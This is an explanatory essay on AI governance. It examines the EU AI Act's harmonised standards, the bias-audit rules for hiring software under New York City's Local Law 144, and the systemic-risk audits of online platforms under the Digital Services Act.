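In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to save time by skipping the final vote on drafts that do well in the *enquiry*, the stage at which national members and other interested parties comment. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the drafters will deal with those comments in the next version of the standard. The two organisations call the measure exceptional and temporary. The first version of a standard may therefore take effect before anyone answers a critic who thinks it neglects some harm.

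Legislators also postponed duties that an elected parliament had already voted for, partly because a private committee was late with the standards. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, lists the late standards among the reasons compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, got 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. Providers of high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover have until August 2028.

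The first finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says "This standard changes everything". The standard covers governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle.

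The committee is preparing more specific standards. Its draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went out for enquiry in May 2026, as did drafts on cybersecurity and logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists the cybersecurity standard for publication in January 2027, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* lists the logging standard for May 2027. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, counts 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in preparation. One of the published standards sets competence requirements for professional AI ethicists, so it may be possible to standardise the training of people who make ethical judgements even if the judgements themselves can't be standardised.

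### Can a standard protect a fundamental right?

The Commission considered adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as the standard for quality management, which could have saved time, but rejected it because it found "foundational differences" between the standard and the AI Act in what they mean by risk and what their management systems are for. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which organisations usually read as uncertainty about their own objectives, whereas the act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. If a system turns away qualified applicants who never find out why and never sue, its provider may meet all its business objectives, but the harm to the applicants still counts under the act.

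This definition protects people better, but somebody still has to say what counts as harm to a fundamental right. The Commission asked for standards that reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Engineers have long experience with health and safety, but courts usually decide case by case whether an interference with a right such as privacy or non-discrimination was justified and went no further than necessary.

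The European Commission's review criteria make it harder to write a standard for an undefined harm. Its officials use a checklist under which a harmonised standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible and show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. These criteria make sense for the strength of a lift cable, but no reproducible test shows whether a hiring system treats applicants with dignity. Drafters can choose a measurable proxy, such as the gap in rejection rates between men and women, or require a procedure, such as a quality management system like the one in EN 18286. Following the procedure can show that a provider looked for effects on people's rights, but not how much interference with those rights is too much.

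This would make little difference to most companion chatbots, because the act's list of high-risk uses does not include companionship. Their makers do have to tell users that they are talking to an AI. Mills notes that this duty took effect on 2 August 2026 and that the Omnibus did not defer it. The disclosure may not help a teenager who depends on a chatbot, since they probably already know that it is an AI.

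### Who gave the committee a mandate?

Suppose JTC 21 decided that a hiring system may reject qualified women at most 2 percentage points more often than qualified men. In setting this seemingly technical limit, the committee would be deciding how much unfairness applicants must accept for the sake of faster hiring. Hadfield and Clark call this a democratic deficit. They argue that institutions answerable to citizens should make trade-offs between efficiency and people's welfare, and that relying on industry standards hands those decisions to private actors. They propose that governments set the outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Clark works at Anthropic, a company that such regulators would oversee.

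The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius had already raised this problem in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). They expected standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights, to do much of the real rule-making. In the letter, Anjinho likewise observes that CEN and CENELEC will have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones.

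The objection is stronger in the EU than elsewhere because the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. Yet the people who write them are hard to identify. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, asked the Commission who the committee's experts worked for, and the Commission replied that it did not know. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the minutes are not public.

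The Commission's main defence is that it controls how the process begins and ends. It writes the request, seven of its officials observe the committee's work, and it can refuse to publish the reference to a finished standard. Parliament and the member states can formally object afterwards, but the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard matches the law. Where the law requires only what is "appropriate", many different standards would match it.

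Defenders also point to the range of participants. Civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts in a questionnaire that one of its own groups launched in March 2025. An association of small businesses chairs the working group responsible for the quality management standard. ANEC, which represents consumers, has experts in every working group and, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), contributed to EN 18286 from the start.

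These facts make it harder to claim that large companies simply write the rules, but they don't settle the matter, because the Commission also says it has no official statistics on whom the members represent. An independent expert may be a consultant with industry clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to declare their clients. Participation also takes years and costs money. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. The environmental coalition with a seat on the committee seems to follow the AI work without actively participating.

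Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a summary of the decision, reports that Anjinho found no maladministration, accepted that the Commission subjects standards to a meaningful review, and encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency. The decision concerns whether the Commission did its job properly, and it is for legislators to decide whether a committee should be making such choices at all.

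A committee might avoid the objection by writing a management standard that leaves value questions open. But then the company answers them, with even less of a mandate than the committee. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt similarly warn in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) that if standards bodies write down only what everyone already agrees on, the hard questions will pass to developers and users, while the standard gives a false sense of safety.

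They propose that the standard require disclosure instead. It would specify minimum tests, documentation and public reports, and leave judgements about harm to people where the system operates, who have a better claim to make them. For a companion app, the standard might require the company to publish how many hours users of each age spend on it, what the chatbot does when someone tries to leave, and how users score on two loneliness questionnaires, so that the company could not report only the more flattering result. The standard would set no limit on any of these. One school district could read the report and reject the app, while another might accept it.

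Requiring companies to publish figures suits disputed harms well, because people who disagree about what matters can use the same figures. Someone still has to make a value choice about what companies must report, but requiring a figure involves fewer such choices than setting a limit. Publication may also change how a company behaves. Coglianese and Lazer count disclosure rules as a basic form of management regulation when the rules are meant to make managers pay attention to how their firm affects others.

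This approach has two weaknesses. Someone with some power over the company has to read the report, and that reader is more likely to be a school district than a lonely 16-year-old. The list can also include only effects that somebody has already thought of. A committee drafting one in 2023 might well have included dependence on companion apps, but it probably would not have asked whether people who use ChatGPT for work see less of their friends, which Zhao and colleagues did not test until three years later.

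## What happens when a disputed harm is turned into a number?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a disclosure rule under which companies publish figures but nobody sets a limit on them. New York City has enforced a similar rule since July 2023, requiring employers to publish how often their hiring software selects men and women of different races.

People disagree about what makes hiring fair. Some think it means applying the same criteria to everyone, while others think it means that no group should do much worse than another. These views can conflict, because the same criteria can produce very unequal results. The city left this disagreement unresolved and chose a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for a harm nobody can measure directly, and told employers how to calculate it.

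### Who has to do what

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers *automated employment decision tools*, software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement by giving applicants a score, a classification or a recommendation. An employer may not use such a tool to screen people for a job or a promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which characteristics the tool will assess. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but this law doesn't require employers to provide one.

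These duties fall on employers and employment agencies, although most of them rent the software from a vendor. A vendor may arrange an audit for its customers but is not responsible for one, according to the FAQ *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023). The auditor must not have worked on the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city does not approve or license auditors.

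An employer that fails to audit, publish or notify faces a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, and every day of unlawful use counts separately. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer whose audit shows a large gap between men and women can publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws still forbid discrimination, and the department passes complaints about it to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

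### From applicants to a ratio

New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the figures. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who move forward, for example to an interview. Its *impact ratio* compares that rate with the rate of the most successful group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

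Suppose 200 men and 20 women apply for a job, and the software selects 80 of the men and 6 of the women. The selection rates are 80/200 = 0.40 and 6/20 = 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

This ratio is below 0.8, which US federal agencies generally treat as evidence of *disparate impact* under the *four-fifths guideline*. Disparate impact means that a practice puts a group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes the guideline as a rule of thumb. A ratio below 0.8 invites scrutiny, but the employer may still be able to show that its criteria were relevant to the job. Local Law 144 doesn't mention the guideline, but it requires the figures needed to apply it.

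If the software had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been 0.875, and with two more it would have been 1.0. Chance alone can easily make that much difference in a group of 20. If every woman had a 40% chance of being selected, the same as the men, the software would still select six or fewer of the 20 about one time in four. With 20,000 men and 2,000 women, a ratio of 0.75 would almost certainly not be due to chance.

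The department's worked examples contain even smaller groups. In one, an employer scores 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women, for "culture fit". Two of the four score above the median, which gives the group an impact ratio of 0.67, but the ratio would have been 1.0 if one more had done so.

An auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the employer must still publish the group's size and selection rate. A percentage is an odd cut-off, because a ratio's reliability depends on the number of people in the group. The four women are 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor would have to include their ratio, but could leave out the ratio for a group of 1,900 in a pool of 100,000. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, employers omitted 20% of the impact ratios on these grounds, mostly those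 for Indigenous groups.

For tools that score people, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, but few employers interview half of everyone who applies. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit ratio is 1.0. If the employer then interviews only the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, but the audit ratio is still 1.0.

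### Pooled, missing and invented data

Pooling data from several employers makes the groups larger. The rules allow it if the employer contributes its own data or has never used the tool before, and the other employers can have been hiring for quite different jobs. A bigger pool makes the ratio steadier, but it can hide what happens at the one company a candidate is applying to. Suppose a bank pools its data with nine other employers:

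| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank | 50 of 100 (50%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Nine other employers | 450 of 900 (50%) | 450 of 900 (50%) | 1.00 |
| All ten together | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 0.96 |

The bank can publish 0.96. Pooling can also produce a gap that no employer caused, if women apply more often than men for jobs that few applicants of either sex get. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*).

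For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for every bias audit that employers, vendors and auditors had published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting the results for one tool and one type of position as one audit. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington are in different industries, but all had posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and some of the results probably came from the same analyses. Readers often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in its audit.

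In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered those with complete data. The city does not let auditors guess the missing data. Gerchick and colleagues therefore calculated how much it could change each ratio. In the example with 20 women, suppose the software also assessed ten people whose sex is unknown. If all ten were women, rejecting them all would make the selection rate for women 6/30 = 0.20 and the ratio 0.50, while selecting them all would make the rate 16/30 = 0.53 and the ratio 1.33.

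On this method, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this is a worst case, because the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

An employer without enough real data can use test data, for which the department has set no requirements. About 16% of the reports used test data. Some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the ratios did not measure how the tool treats people.

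### Most employers published nothing

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to act as job seekers and search employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates among 391 employers. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so employers of warehouse or restaurant staff may behave differently.

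The rest did not necessarily break the law. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool counts. When no report appears, the employer may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*, because outsiders cannot tell compliance from evasion. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

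Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that the study recorded were below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer with a low ratio would have a reason not to post it, because it could help someone sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues note that a federal lawsuit can cost much more than the city's penalties, which total at most $547,500 a year. The evidence is consistent with employers hiding bad results but does not prove that they did, since nobody outside can count the audits they withheld.

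Gerchick and colleagues' results look much worse, because 53% of their audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two findings are closer than they seem, because the city's template produces 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and 14 for combinations), and a low ratio for one small group is enough to put an audit in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparing men with women overall. Some of the tools may discriminate, but the figure does not mean that half of them do.

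### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had examined bias audits from 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt of DCI, a firm that sells such audits, reports that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted the results.

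The department had taken the 32 names from lists by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union. Those lists included only companies that had published something, so an employer that ignored the law completely would not have been on either one.

For the others, the department relied on complaints, and Hoodline (2026) reports that two came in during the period under review. A rejected candidate has little reason to suspect a missing audit, and complaining was difficult. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% were misrouted, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violators no one had complained about, or to investigate all of the possible violations the Comptroller had found, citing limited resources.

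The city has since become more ambitious. The department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and the mayor has given the department more money and staff. According to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws. In November 2026, the law firm WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* advised companies to list their automated hiring tools.

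So far there is more evidence of preparation than of penalties under Local Law 144. In late August, a briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still described the Comptroller's review as the main development under the law. A bill from May would create a city AI office with a complaint portal. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a study of how hiring tools and other algorithms affect employees.

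### What the ratio leaves out

An impact ratio compares how often groups succeed, not whether a hiring tool picks people who can do the job. An employer could choose at random and, with enough applicants, get a ratio close to 1.0. A personality quiz with a perfect ratio might reject good applicants of every race for no reason. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the test for any screening device under the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is whether it measures what the job requires. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these rules. A strength test for firefighters might be justified even if it gave women a ratio far below 0.8.

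Burrows also warns that the Trump administration is attacking the disparate-impact rules. If federal agencies stop acting on low ratios, employers will have less to fear from publishing them, but the published figures will also have fewer consequences.

Local Law 144 requires ratios only for sex and race. In 2023 the EEOC settled its first case about algorithmic hiring bias, against a company whose software automatically screened out older applicants. An audit of that software under Local Law 144 could have shown a ratio of 1.0 for every group, because it would not have compared applicants by age.

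Age would be fairly easy to add, but disability would not. A single ratio for disabled applicants would group wheelchair users with people who stammer, and a tool that scores recorded speech might harm only those who stammer. An auditor would have to examine how the tool works, without a set formula to follow.

Employers also do not have to publish a ratio for human recruiters. Wright and colleagues point out that a woman who reads that a tool has a ratio of 0.75 therefore cannot tell whether she would have a better chance with a human recruiter.

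### Is a narrow number better than none?

The best argument for the ratio is that other people can check it. Gerchick and colleagues caught reports in which a group's selection rate did not match the numbers of applicants in the same table. The Comptroller's staff could review the department's 32 cases again and reach a different result. Outsiders could not have checked the companion app's ISO certificate this way, because the company did not disclose its threshold or its monthly figures.

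Measuring may also change what employers do. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making companies pause and discuss whether they need these tools at all. One employer told them it had stopped using the tools for jobs in New York.

The figures are not always comparable, because auditors disagreed about which group to use as the benchmark. As a result, 54% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues studied had at least one ratio above 1, which the definition rules out. A city can fix much of this. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register, a standard format and a range for each ratio that reflects the missing data.

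When a disputed harm is turned into a number, it is hard to stop the number from replacing the question it was meant to help answer. The council asked for an impartial evaluation that "shall include but not be limited to" a test for disparate impact. The department then specified some calculations as a minimum, and nearly every auditor reported only the groups on the required list. One vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit apparently did not give the number of applicants in each group.

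A number also becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve it, an observation that Wright and colleagues trace to the psychologist Donald Campbell and the economist Charles Goodhart. In the example with 20 women, an employer worried about its ratio of 0.75 can raise it to 0.875 by letting one more woman through to the interview, even if the interviewer then turns her down.

Wright and colleagues would still consider a legal minimum for the ratio, even an arbitrary one, because employers may now find it safer to hide a low figure than to fix the tool. A minimum would give the city a criterion, but it would also make employers more tempted to adjust the figure. It would do less damage if employers below it had to show that the tool measures what the job requires, and if meeting it did not count as proof of fairness. The federal guideline already works roughly like this.

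Much also depends on how closely the proxy matches the harm. Unequal selection rates are at least part of what many people mean by unfair hiring. The hours teenagers spend on a companion app are a weaker proxy for dependence, because heavy use can reflect enjoyment as well as compulsion.

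## What do auditors check when the risk itself is undefined?

The European Union requires auditors of large online platforms to decide whether each company has properly assessed and reduced the "systemic risks" of its service, a much vaguer job than applying the formula New York City gave its auditors. This duty comes from the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms and search engines. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Wikipedia, the fashion retailer Zalando and several porn sites.

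### What counts as a systemic risk

*Explaining systemic risk* (Rijo, 2026) describes systemic risks as those that arise from how a service is built and used. The DSA names several kinds: the spread of illegal content, and negative effects on fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being. It sets no minimum size for these effects. Companies must consider how severe and how probable each risk is, but there is no official scale for either. Their countermeasures need only be "reasonable, proportionate and effective".

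A single threshold would have to suit a shoe shop, an encyclopaedia and a video app. It would also have to quantify harm to public debate, which nobody knows how to do. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel compares the DSA's approach to a hot potato. Legislators pass the question of what counts as due care to companies, auditors, regulators and campaigners, who are expected to reach a consensus as they pass it among themselves.

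Many of these risks involve AI, because most large platforms use a *recommender system*, software that predicts what each person will watch or click on and ranks content accordingly. In November 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these rules, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the "rabbit hole effect" of its main feed. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that someone who lingers on a video about sadness or body image gets more of them, and that this repetition may do harm even if every video is lawful.

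The rules now cover a chatbot too, because the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). If ChatGPT follows the same timetable as the first services on the list, its first audit will be due around the end of 2027.

### From self-assessment to a possible fine

The company must assess its own risks and choose measures to reduce them at least once a year, and also before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. It then hires and pays an outside auditor, who reaches a conclusion on each obligation: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the conclusion is either of the last two, the auditor recommends changes. The company replies in an *audit implementation report*, where it can refuse a recommendation if it gives reasons.

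These documents go to the European Commission and a national regulator, and the company has to publish them within three months of receiving the audit. The company may black out confidential passages, but the Commission expects it to mark each one and justify the removal to the regulators.

A negative opinion carries no penalty of its own. The Commission makes its own findings and can then accept binding promises from the company or fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) counts 58 requests for information from the Commission, 15 of which had led to investigations and one to a fine. Systemic risk was the most common subject of the requests.

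On paper, then, the DSA provides evidence, an independent judgement and a possible consequence. The missing element of accountability is the criterion.

### Why almost every platform fails

Auditors examined 19 services in the first round, in 2024, and all except Wikipedia received at least one negative conclusion, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. In the second round, all but two of the 25 services that owed a report, the shopping app Temu and the porn site XNXX, had published one by December 2025. Nineteen of the 23 that published received a negative overall opinion. Snapchat's was positive with comments, and Stripchat, an adult webcam site, received the only fully positive one. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

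These results sound worse than they are, because a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. KPMG found that auditors reached a negative conclusion on 6% of obligations in the second round, down from 11% in the first. If a platform had a 6% chance of failing each of 75 obligations, independently of the others, its chance of passing all of them would be 0.94⁷⁵, or about 1%. In practice failures cluster, since a company with poor records tends to fail several obligations at once, but even a careful company can easily miss one.

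Auditors found some narrow failures. Several platforms, for example, did not publish the accuracy of their automated moderation separately for each EU language. The most common failure in the second round concerned the duty to tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can contest it. The table uses KPMG's figures to compare the auditors' conclusions on that duty with those on systemic risk.

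| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report content about the decision | 19% | 19% | 43% | 19% |
| Identify and assess systemic risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how recommender systems and other features affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

There are so few reports that 5% is a single platform. An auditor can see whether an email went out late, but has little basis for faulting a company whose assessment of its effect on elections merely seems thin. That is a more likely explanation for these results than platforms managing risks to democracy better than they send emails, though the latter is possible. KPMG, which sells these audits, also attributes the many comments on systemic risk to how broad and subjective the duties are.

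The overall opinions are also a poor guide to which services are dangerous. Wikipedia had the best result in the first round and the largest share of negative conclusions in the second. Part of the change may come from how KPMG counted. Wikipedia's auditor gave one opinion on each article of the law, and KPMG applied it to every obligation in that article.

### Companies supply the criteria

*Audit criteria* are the benchmarks against which an auditor decides whether a company has met an obligation. EU rules require auditors to state these criteria. Holznagel, who read most of the first-round reports, expected auditors to explain what the law's open terms require. But in its audit of Facebook, the accounting firm EY mostly copied the text of the law and added the definitions that Facebook's managers had supplied. Under its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, EY would not give opinions on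 legal interpretation.

For example, platforms must suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook set the threshold at seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user in the country concerned for 24 hours. Holznagel finds this surprisingly lenient, but EY never said whether it was acceptable.

The second round worked much the same way. In the audit of its app store, Google declared itself responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks". The social network X took on the same responsibility in its audit. An auditor who accepts such benchmarks is checking whether a company follows its own reading of the law, much as a certifier under ISO/IEC 42001 checks a company against risk thresholds that the company had chosen.

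Auditors can cite the Commission's rules for these audits, under which they define their criteria using information from the company, including its benchmarks. Holznagel admits that the wording is ambiguous but replies that auditors' job under the DSA is to assess compliance with the law, which requires interpreting it. Two auditors might then read "frequently" differently, as two judges might. Holznagel sees this as an advantage because hearing several perspectives can help people reach a consensus.

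Even under the present approach, the reports disclose some of the companies' definitions. Before the first round, people outside Facebook could not argue that seven violations was too many, because they did not know the number.

### Thin testing

Without a criterion for the risk itself, auditors mostly checked procedures. EY inspected how YouTube scored the probability and severity of each risk, but Holznagel found no sign that EY had questioned the scores or looked for risks that YouTube had missed. Albert, in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, describes a similar reluctance over new features. At least three auditors advised companies to write clearer policies on when a launch requires a new risk assessment. None of them said that a particular launch should have had one, a judgment that would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

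Auditors did not go much further with recommender systems. EY compared YouTube's documentation and code with its public description of how it ranks videos, but expressed no opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of the algorithms. Its report gave as reasons that algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's of LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel argues that these possible flaws are reasons to test an algorithm, not to exclude it from the audit.

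Auditors also used different methods for the same duty. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. Platforms must let users change how the recommender system chooses content for them. On YouTube, EY changed the settings and checked that the recommendations changed too. On Facebook and Instagram, the same firm checked only that the settings were available and easy to reach. KPMG wrote that it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's settings had worked throughout the year.

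The methods for protecting children also varied. The DSA bans advertising that uses profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. EY reported that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no error rate. For Meta, EY accepted the user's stated age as enough for reasonable certainty, so a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19 would count as an adult.

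TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its evidence, while the other platforms passed with no stronger evidence. An auditor who wants to keep a client may learn from this to say less about what it could not check. Solarova and colleagues studied only the public versions of four reports by two firms, so confidential annexes may describe more thorough tests.

They trace the problem to methods from financial auditing, in which an auditor confirms that a control exists and works on the day of the visit. A control on a company's accounts will probably work the same way next month, but a recommender system keeps learning from its users, so its behavior may change after the audit. A platform's own explanations can also mislead an auditor. Earlier research found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts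 that had never commented on anything.

Solarova and colleagues propose testing the algorithm's behaviour with simulated users. An auditor could create accounts that act like 15-year-olds, have half of them linger on sad videos, and count how many more such videos those accounts receive over the next week than the other half. The results would depend on details such as session length, and someone would still have to decide how many sad videos are too many. But the auditor would at least have measured the rabbit hole effect instead of reading the company's description of it.

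### X changes its auditor

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. X hired FTI Consulting, which was much more critical. Although the Commission had opened an investigation in December 2023 that covered X's handling of systemic risks, FTI still assessed X's duties in that area. It was the only auditor in the first round to reach negative conclusions on them.

According to Albert, FTI found that X had not properly analysed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had assessed the data risks separately but did not provide the document. FTI also criticised X for treating its policy of leaving some borderline posts up, but showing them to fewer people, only as a way of reducing risk. FTI expected X to consider that leaving such posts up could also create risk.

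X declined to carry out the recommendations. It argued that the investigation was still open, that the scope of the duties was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the second round, it hired another firm, BDO, which reached no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

BDO's *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers 75 requirements. BDO gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. Another 14 concerned situations that had not arisen during the year, so BDO examined only how X had planned to handle them. It left the remaining ten untested because of the Commission's investigation. BDO found no breaches but gave X a negative overall opinion because of those ten, and said the opinion would otherwise have been positive with comments. KPMG notes that the auditors of Facebook and Instagram, in a similar position, issued no overall opinion.

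BDO explained that it had not seen the documents and criteria behind the Commission's investigation, so it could not identify every risk or design adequate tests. Its approach follows guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body to which BDO, EY, Deloitte and KPMG belong. In the first round, auditors taking the same approach gave no opinion on how AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok managed systemic risks. Albert suspects that auditors also fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

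The argument would apply to every audit, since a regulator might always know something that the auditor does not. Holznagel finds no exception in the DSA for duties under investigation, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests. FTI's audit shows that an auditor can report what it found and add that the Commission may have further evidence.

Albert believes that X replaced FTI with a firm it could expect to withhold an opinion. The sequence of events fits this but doesn't prove the motive. The DSA allows a company to change auditors, AliExpress did so in the same year, and some other EU rules require rotation to keep auditors from growing too close to their clients. Either way, the public lost an independent view of whether X had fixed the problems FTI found.

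In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules, not for its handling of systemic risks. The US government has since announced that it will join Elon Musk, X's owner, in trying to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to correct its violations (BSS, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*, 2026).

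### Shared criteria or more paperwork?

If the problem of undefined risk is easing, audit reports should be converging on common expectations. KPMG sees progress. In the first round, auditors commented that about half of the platforms lacked a formal process for assessing risks, and by the second most had one. Negative conclusions on recommender systems fell to zero, from between 13% and 25% of the total on each duty a year earlier. But those duties are to explain how a system ranks content and to offer a version without profiling, so a platform can meet both and still steer teenagers towards increasingly extreme content.

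Campaign groups that read the risk assessments themselves were less impressed. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compared how the first two sets of assessments covered elections and public debate, and found no substantive change. ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) concludes that the assessments are unlikely to provide meaningful accountability in their current form. KPMG and these groups could both be right, because a company can improve its procedures without learning anything new about its effects. The auditors encourage this, since much of their advice is to improve documentation.

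The third round provides the best evidence that criteria are forming, at least for protecting children. In July 2025 the Commission issued non-binding but specific guidelines on the subject. Under these guidelines, for example, asking users their age is no longer enough, and platforms should not switch on AI chatbots for minors automatically. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that most companies now compare their own practices with the guidelines. They wrote on 1 December 2026, when some companies had not yet published, so there is no full count of this round's opinions yet.

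Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its users, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant. Here an auditor judged the substance of a company's decision as well as its paperwork. The guidelines don't fully explain the verdict, because FTI had reached the same one a year earlier, when the guidelines were only a few months old. Auditors can evidently interpret an open term when they are willing to. In the second round, another auditor failed a platform for manipulative design, citing its infinite scroll and time-limited offers.

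According to Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, the audits have also helped regulators, who went through the first year's reports to find the most common risks. The regulators and the Commission then published a joint list of common risks and ways to reduce them. Auditors also have more to check companies against, because the third round includes a code of conduct on disinformation, with 44 commitments for the platforms that signed it.

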